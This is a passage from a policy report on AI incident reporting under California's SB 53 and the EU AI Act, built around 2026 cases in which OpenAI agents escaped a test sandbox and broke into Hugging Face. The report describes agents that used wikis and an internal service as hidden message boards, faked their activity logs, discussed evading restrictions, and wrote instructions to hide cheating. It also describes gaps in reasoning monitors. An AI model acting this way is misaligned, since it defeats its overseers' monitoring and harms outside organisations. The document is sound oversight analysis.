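The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of event:

| Event | Condition for reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results |
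| Someone loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

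- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evading the control of its developer or user
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight

These conditions exclude some events that most people would call serious. If a criminal gang stole a model's weights, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone got hurt. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's data, the developer might not have to report that either. Arnold and Llerena object that the government and the public would already know about most events involving mass harm.

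The words "single incident" also make it important how incidents are counted. Suppose an AI agent breaks into four companies and does $300 million of damage at each. The total of $1.2 billion is over the threshold if the break-ins count as one incident, but each is well below it if they count as four. Sidhu and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines the word "incident" on its own, so the developer would have considerable freedom to choose how to count them.

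### Reports, secrecy and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Both deadlines start at discovery, but the law doesn't specify whether that means when an engineer notices something strange or when a lawyer decides that it qualifies.

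The report California requires can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the worst fact, even though NHTSA's form asked for more than California's does. A California developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, while NHTSA required Cruise to update its report after ten days.

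Developers and the public can file reports through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. It can share reports with the legislature, the governor and other government bodies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information. Because the annual report won't show which company reported what, readers won't be able to compare a company's count with independent records.

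The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report an incident for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for them.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a $1 million fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident if the chance of exposure is 30%. That might be enough to persuade a company to report if it trusts the state to keep the report secret, since a secret report does it little harm. It probably wouldn't persuade a company that expects a leak to drive customers away.

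### Who can blow the whistle

SB 53 bans retaliation for disclosing certain dangers or violations, but it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," not contractors. Protected employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to act, but the law doesn't mention journalists. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

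California's AI safety law protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* concludes that employees generally have no protection until harm has occurred, but the enacted text is somewhat better than that, because such a danger can exist before anyone is hurt. The employee still has to connect the problem to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

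SB 53 also protects employees who reveal a violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. The protection for revealing a failure to report depends on how the law defines an incident. Suppose a safety engineer learns that a model broke into another company's servers and that her employer has told no one. If the break-in doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident, SB 53 didn't require her employer to report it, and she can't claim to be exposing a failure to report. She would have to rely on the harder argument about catastrophic danger, or on other California laws.

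### How the definition shrank in 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have covered much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, sets out the wording of July 8:

| | Draft of July 8, 2025 | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to weights | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or injury |
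| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 people or $1 billion, from one incident |

Some changes made the law stricter. The minimum number of casualties fell from 100 to 50, and the 24-hour deadline was a late addition. But the enacted law leaves out a fifth kind of incident that the committee had proposed, in which a model reaches a danger threshold set by its developer for the first time. Including it would have produced reports before anything went wrong.

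The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, that the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", partly by limiting some categories of incident to events that "actually result in harm". They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

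The two analyses quote letters from some of the opponents. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked for an end to "vague triggers" and for more time to investigate before reporting. They also complained that the words "scheme, or course of conduct" greatly widened the definition of catastrophic risk, and the enacted law leaves those words out. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, came close to asking for an actual-harm rule when it objected that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done".

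The Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations were still unhappy in September. They argued that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that $1 million is too much for a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

OpenAI also opposed the bill, and Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in its letter that without such a law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

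It isn't clear who asked for the injury requirement. The San Francisco Public Press traced many of the late changes to September 2–5 and found that California's legislature doesn't publish who requests an amendment. The staff of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". They declined to name everyone involved in the amendments.

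OpenAI and a political group funded partly by its president pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align New York's RAISE Act with California's SB 53, the Public Press reports. The bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions on accountability and liability, but Sidhu and colleagues confirm that the final act adopts California's definition of an incident.

Companies may lawfully argue for a narrow definition, and legislators may accept or reject the argument. This differs from misreporting a count, as Walter Cardin did when he omitted injuries from TVA's counts even though the rule plainly required him to record them. Opponents of a broad definition can also have good reasons, such as the risk of overwhelming investigators with minor reports, which the FAA faced.

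But a narrow legal definition can lower the number of reported incidents more than misreporting could. If an AI developer helps keep a type of event out of the definition, it can leave those events unreported without risking prosecution.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safety filters turned off. It had tried to confine them to an isolated environment, but they escaped and searched for the answers to the test. Nobody was physically hurt, and OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily.

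Arnold and Llerena tested the breach against the definition. The breach doesn't fit the three categories that require harm, because it injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The only remaining category is deception of the developer, and the breach would have to meet every part of it.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, however, independent investigators reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs seems like a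 clear attempt to mislead whoever reads them.

**Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition too. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company. An incident that began during a test is exempt only if the test was designed to elicit the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes evaluations like OpenAI's.

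**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in AI make models more capable of doing damage, and that a breach with limited costs and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and this breach involved both. The law doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or compared with what.

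Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a sensible reason not to collect a report whenever someone steals an AI company's customer list. It is less convincing here, because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack. Snow also spoke before the investigators published their findings about the faked logs, so the office may have had less evidence of deception than the public has now. Those findings might not change the result, since they don't settle whether the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

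The wording dropped from the July 2025 draft would probably have made a difference for the Hugging Face breach. Under that draft, a loss of control only had to cause financial or property damage, and Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in to its systems. The draft's deception category also had no separate test of catastrophic risk. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

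A developer has to know a lot about an incident to decide whether it is reportable under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena consider this backwards because reports are meant to produce that information. The requirement also leaves the first judgment to the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, just as hospital staff decide where a patient caught an infection.

Mission Local adds that later incidents at Anthropic and Meta, in which AI systems got into other organizations' systems without permission, fell outside the law as well. California's first annual report could therefore truthfully show no critical safety incidents in a year when several developers admitted that their models had done this. A count of zero also wouldn't show whether developers were complying with the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear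 to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar for harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a *serious incident*, which covers events or malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to certain harms. Under Article 73, the deadline depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
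| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

In the EU, a single death or serious illness can count as a serious incident, even if it didn't involve a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. If faulty medical software led a doctor to give one patient a fatal dose, that could be a serious incident in the EU, but it wouldn't be a critical safety incident in California unless it also involved a loss of control or something else on the state's list.

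California's definition is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it includes some deception that hasn't hurt anyone, while the EU's requires harm that has occurred. The EU definition would cover the Hugging Face breach only if the breach seriously damaged property or violated rules that protect fundamental rights. When KQED reported on the breach, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data, which could matter a great deal under EU privacy law.

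Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties on these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it. It also requires them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention, within five days. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit this category, which requires no injury. But one of the two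 models was unreleased, and it is less clear how the EU's rules apply to a model its developer has used only for internal tests.

An incident report to the EU might eventually help American officials because, according to Arnold and Llerena, the Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

### Proposals to change SB 53

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, so that they would notice if a model hacked into other systems or obtained private data. OpenAI also wanted stricter security rules for the whole development process.

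But if the definition of an incident stayed the same, developers could detect many more break-ins and still have nothing to report to the state.

Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had given a similar warning in 2025, when it argued for fewer state rules because early-stage companies often can't afford to comply. Kimura still thought the new safeguards might be necessary.

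Wiener's position has shifted a little. In November 2025 he said he had no plans to update SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After the Hugging Face breach, he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't done because AI was changing so quickly.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead.

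Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. The department isn't required to review what counts as a critical safety incident, and changing that definition would take a new act of the legislature.

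## How AI developers counted their own incidents in 2026

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and no regulator kept a public count of such events in 2026. What outsiders know comes from the developers' own announcements and from people whose systems the AI agents reached. This table compares when five cases happened with when the public heard of them:

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
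| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | September 16, 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | September 16, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May and June 2026 | September 4, 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
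| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16 (the breach) and July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The first two cases come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, which adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in in early September. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

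Other OpenAI cases are harder to date. The company acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after third parties reported it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. On October 5 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that Wikimedia reported this and OpenAI did not.

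Outsiders reported the Hugging Face, wiki, RubyGems and Wikimedia incidents before OpenAI did. OpenAI was the first to disclose the file uploads, which seem to have affected few people outside the company. OpenAI may volunteer only its harmless incidents, but outsiders can discover only the incidents that reach them, so they would have reported some of these first even if OpenAI were entirely open. Anthropic did not disclose only harmless incidents, since it announced break-ins at other organizations itself.

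### What OpenAI knew before July 21

The Hugging Face breach has the most complete timeline because OpenAI published one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which gives dates for what the agents did and what staff noticed.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Agents began using the service as a message board, and on May 26 one found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On July 4 the agents overloaded Artifactory and took it down. The security team opened an incident the next day, and its repairs wiped the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know about the board or its significance.

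By July 8 the agents had rebuilt the board, and from July 10 they used leaked passwords and unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. An alert led OpenAI to its own agents on July 19, and OpenAI connected them to the attack the next day. It notified Hugging Face and announced its role on July 21.

One day from making the connection to announcing it is fast. But a discovery clock could have started much earlier, depending on what counts as discovery. Suppose a rule like California's, with 15 days to report, had covered these events:

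| Start of the clock | Deadline | Announcement on July 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26: agents reach the internet, and a team notices at about this time | June 10 | Nearly six weeks late |
| July 5: security team opens an incident | July 20 | One day late |
| July 20: staff connect the agents to Hugging Face | August 4 | Two weeks early |

The last start date is fair for the breach itself, which had not yet happened in May. The first start date makes sense only if the rule also covers agents that escape their limits inside the company. A report at that earlier stage would have been more useful to Hugging Face.

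OpenAI might have noticed sooner if it had monitored its models' written reasoning during the evaluations that led to the breach. It already used software to do this in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The lack of monitoring kept the company from learning about an incident, as the honor system at Dallas–Fort Worth had, though there is no evidence that OpenAI left the monitors off for that purpose. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluations.

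The first announcement left many questions open. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26.

### Eighteen days for the outside investigators

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the breach. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping it check what the models had done on the two companies' networks. It said METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would assess how the models had behaved.

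METR and Redwood agreed to look at only 18 days, from June 26 through July 13, Mission Local reports. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The 18 days cover the attack on Hugging Face, but they begin a month after OpenAI's staff first saw the message board and end six days before the alert that exposed the agents. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of what its employees knew in May and how they responded in July. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said there was still an open question about "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

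The limits meant that the investigators could test the models' conduct much better than the company's, even though an organization that games its count does so through its staff. The limits can be explained innocently, since METR and Redwood specialize in how models behave and a narrow job is quicker to finish. OpenAI also didn't keep the dates they couldn't examine secret. It published many of them, including the embarrassing one in late May.

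### Why OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki

AI agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents used the site to exchange messages about how to complete technical tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

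Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarizes the Reuters story, gives their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft data centers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site.

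Stan (2026) stresses in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that the researchers found the edits just by searching the open web. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. The company at first told Reuters that it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't been allowed to read, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On September 5, the day after the story appeared, it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

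OpenAI later said it hadn't published the episode because the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported, according to CNA.

It is reasonable to say the agents' activity on the wiki was not a security incident if that term means getting into a system or seeing data without permission. The public can edit wikis like this one, so the agents may not have had to break in, whereas at Hugging Face they used other people's passwords. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the wiki activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that based on its own analysis.

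But the wiki's moderator still had to clean up after thousands of posts, however OpenAI classified them. The agents were also discussing how to evade their developer's restrictions, which matters even if the wiki's security was never at risk. OpenAI had also previously published problems that weren't security incidents. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on July 20, reported that a model built for long tasks had misbehaved during internal use and that OpenAI had suspended access to the model as a result. So a problem did not normally have to be a security incident for OpenAI to publish it.

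OpenAI had already reported in August that agents had found ways to communicate during training when they weren't supposed to, often after one of them left a note in an outside system. Another example of this behavior would have taught researchers little more about what AI agents are capable of.

Someone counting incidents would have learned a lot from the repeat cases. A second case shows that the first wasn't a fluke, and 17,000 posts on someone else's website are evidence of scale. Network Rail couldn't leave out a sprained wrist just because it had already reported a similar one. If developers reported only new kinds of behavior, their counts would fall as familiar failures became more common.

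The resemblance also weakens the first reason. OpenAI wrote in August that unauthorized message boards were "at the heart of" the Hugging Face breach, which it called a warning shot for the world. If the wiki resembled those boards, it probably wasn't too minor to mention. OpenAI might have been comparing the wiki to a milder, earlier report, but then the number of posts would have been new.

OpenAI said the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so wouldn't have belonged in the report on it. That explains only why that report left it out. The Straits Times has a simpler explanation for the delay, which is that executives were busy dealing with the consequences of the breach. If so, OpenAI had no need to define what counts as an incident until journalists asked.

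OpenAI did not game a count by this report's definition, because no rule required it to report the wiki and it hadn't stated a total. But the result was much the same as reclassification. People inside the company knew about an event, put it in a category they didn't publish, and explained the category only after outsiders had found the event.

### OpenAI's reporting framework of September 16

Twelve days after the story, OpenAI introduced a procedure for publishing cases of *misalignment*, its term for behavior that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of such cases, including the two file uploads. In another case, an unreleased model wrote instructions telling an agent to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating.

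Any employee can flag a possible incident. The safety and alignment teams then investigate what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. They assign it to one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
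| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, or may require notifying third parties | None |

If an employee flags a simple case on a Monday and the clock starts that day, OpenAI should publish it by Tuesday of the following week, and a case on the second track by Wednesday of the week after that. These targets are ambitious compared with the eleven months OpenAI took to publish the October 2025 upload. OpenAI also said it would publish cases it hadn't fully explained or fixed, and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company promised to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

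Under its reporting plan, OpenAI can take the longest to report the incidents most likely to have hurt someone. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). American workplace rules instead set shorter deadlines for more serious harm, giving employers eight hours to report a death and seven days to log a cut that needs stitches.

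OpenAI has a good reason for some delay. If its agents have found an unknown flaw in another company's software, publishing the details before that company can fix it would help criminals. But this only justifies holding back the technical details, not the fact that an incident happened. In July OpenAI announced its part in the breach within two days of the alert and published the details five weeks later.

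The same teams investigate a case, choose its track and decide whether to publish it. An outsider cannot tell whether a case is on the slow track because it is complicated or because it is embarrassing. OpenAI says it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave. It said the reports covered neither all the cases it knew about nor the full range of severity. The warning is honest, and it means that no one should praise the company for having only six incidents. Readers also can't tell from the reports whether things are getting better. If OpenAI publishes six cases one quarter and three the next, its models may have improved, or its staff may have put more cases on the slow track.

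### More than 80 losses of control

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public.

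The larger number comes from OpenAI, but descriptions of it vary:

- NPR quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing".
- Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.
- Mint refers to at least 80 "reported cyber incidents".

These could be very different things. An agent that leaves a forbidden note in OpenAI's own package service is out of control but hasn't attacked anyone. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the 80 are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint does describe some more serious cases, such as OpenAI models obtaining non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

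The gap between the 80 incidents on OpenAI's private list and the 27 in the public record therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 53 incidents. If its staff log every training run in which agents escape their limits, and 30 runs posted on the same wiki, the private list would have 30 entries where the public record has one. At the other extreme, all 80 could be separate episodes, two-thirds of which the public never heard about. Some may also have been waiting on the slow track in November. OpenAI never presented its public cases as a complete list, and said in September that they weren't.

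California says it can't tell how large the problem is either, because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If OpenAI answers, its most useful response would be a list showing which public entry, if any, matches each private one.

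No court has ruled on any of these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the lawsuit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He also said that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the breach to understand its models' misbehavior, and would keep working with Bonta's office. His first point is partly fair. Nobody has published comparable internal totals for Anthropic or Meta, so OpenAI may look worse partly because a state asked it for a number.

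### One incident or 17,000 posts

Staff at OpenAI, or at any other developer, could count the same events in several ways without saying anything false. The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki show how far apart the totals can be:

| Unit of count | Hugging Face | German wiki |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episode | 1 | 1 |
| Outside party affected | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Agent taking part | About 700 | Not known |
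| Recorded act | About 17,600 actions | About 17,000 posts |

The second party in the Hugging Face column is a customer of Modal, a cloud platform. An agent broke into the customer's application on July 9 and kept it as a base for later attacks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives the number of actions. Actions and posts are different units, so adding them together would be meaningless. Still, a critic who counts acts would find tens of thousands of incidents where a company that counts episodes has two.

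None of these units is right for every purpose. A count of episodes gives the wiki the same weight as a single file upload. A count of acts measures mostly how busy the agents were, and Wikimedia's millions of requests would dominate the total. The number of outside parties may be the most useful count for a regulator who wants to know how many people an incident affected, but it leaves out everything that happened inside OpenAI.

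Developers seem to count incidents differently. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three organizations, and the company counted the next break-in as its fourth incident, which suggests that it counts each organization separately. By that method, the Hugging Face breach would be at least two incidents. Ranking the companies by their stated totals would therefore favor OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety, much as Apple's change of method made its cars look better.

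The unit could also affect what OpenAI pays. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, a defendant would owe $200,000. Counting the 700 agents at Hugging Face would make the penalty $1.75 million for that breach alone, and counting the 17,000 wiki posts would make it $42.5 million. These sums aren't predictions, because the violations may be something else, such as misleading statements.

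### Which methods the record shows in use

Developers could use any of the methods found in other industries, from not looking to publishing a bare description. The evidence that they did so in 2026 is uneven:

| Method | Evidence from 2026 | How strong it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not looking | OpenAI didn't monitor reasoning in the tests behind the breach | OpenAI admits the gap, but its motive is unknown |
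| Narrow definition | OpenAI left out the wiki as no security incident | OpenAI gave this reason itself |
| Delay and merging | OpenAI often held findings until it had several to publish together | OpenAI admits it |
| Limits on outside checks | METR and Redwood couldn't examine OpenAI's own conduct | The investigators describe the limits |
| Suppression | California says OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up | Unproven allegation |
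| Blaming another party | None found for these incidents | Conjecture |
| Choosing a unit to lower the total | Companies' units seem to differ | Conjecture as to motive |

The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes a passage from the framework in which OpenAI wrote that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited to combine several cases or put them in the documents it publishes with new models. The delay was probably habit, since researchers commonly collect several examples before writing a paper. Even so, a reader in the spring of 2026 couldn't have known about the October 2025 upload.

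These methods lowered what the public could count, but the record contains no evidence of intent like the documents in Walter Cardin's desk drawers. Statistics can't settle intent either. At Network Rail, investigators could compare moderate injuries with severe ones over five years. AI developers have published a few dozen cases in different formats over a few months, and their totals come with a warning not to use them as rates. If the lawsuit goes ahead, internal messages may become public and show whether anyone chose a definition to keep information about the wiki from getting out.

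### Publishing what no law requires

The same record contains a good deal of evidence against gaming. Though California didn't require it, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, published a long technical account, and revealed the embarrassing fact that a team had seen warning signs in May. It also invited outside investigators when, as far as anyone has shown, it could have refused. Anthropic and Meta also announced intrusions that the law didn't cover.

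Fear of exposure could explain some of this. By the time OpenAI found its agents in Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had strong reason to look for the attacker. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the chance of exposure was high and the penalty for being caught hiding would have been enormous, so even a company that cared only about its reputation would have confessed quickly.

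That explanation doesn't work for the long-task model that OpenAI wrote about on July 20, which had misbehaved in limited internal use, where outsiders were unlikely to find out. OpenAI could probably also have kept the October upload and the hidden mistakes in the September reports to itself. When exposure is very unlikely, the theoretical model predicts that a developer will stay silent unless publishing itself brings a benefit.

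A developer may well benefit from disclosing an incident. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing the model's use and telling people why, although he thought it failed to see how serious the problem was. Disclosing a frightening incident can also advertise how powerful a product is. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the first announcement about Hugging Face was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His explanation is more plausible for a break-in that demonstrates unusual skill than for a model uploading a file to fake a citation.

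Publishing a framework can also influence future rules. OpenAI hopes its framework will be a first step towards an industry standard, and a company that writes the first version has more say over what counts as an incident. OpenAI was also under pressure to offer something. Fifteen states had demanded transparency about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

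OpenAI's stated reason is that other developers may meet the same problems and that outsiders need evidence they can examine for themselves. It also said at the time that the industry hasn't solved alignment well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. That would be an awkward admission for a company that only wanted to reassure customers and investors, so the stated reason deserves some credit, and many of its employees presumably believe it.

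A developer can have all of these motives at once, and different motives favor publishing different incidents. Credit, publicity and scientific interest are reasons to publish behavior that is new or impressive. They give little reason to publish the wiki incident, which was repetitive and tiresome for the wiki's moderator, and OpenAI did not publish it.

California's lawsuit may make AI developers less willing to count their own incidents. The number in it that worries people most is one that OpenAI compiled and gave to investigators, and an attorney general would have no such total to quote if a developer never kept a list.

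## Which reporting rules are hard to game

A developer worried about what its incident list might reveal can keep a shorter list, unless someone independent checks it. It is hard to keep the checker independent when the company chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial of a remedy, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The trial is the strongest evidence that changing the rules can make reports more honest.

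### Gujarat's pollution auditors

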